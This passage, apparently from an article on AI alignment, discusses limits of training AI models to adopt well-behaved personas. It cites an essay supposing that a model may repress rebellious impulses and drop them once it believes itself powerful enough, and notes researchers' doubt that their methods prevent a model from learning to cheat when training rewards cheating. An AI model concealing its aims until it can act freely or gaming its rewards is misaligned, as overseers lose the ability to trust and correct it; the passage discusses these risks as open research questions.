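Such examples might still fail when they matter most. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that a well-behaved character may have rebellious impulses that it represses. A model playing that character might stop repressing them once it believed it was powerful enough not to need to care what people think. Nobody has evidence either way, because no model has been in that position. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its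 training rewarded cheating, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.
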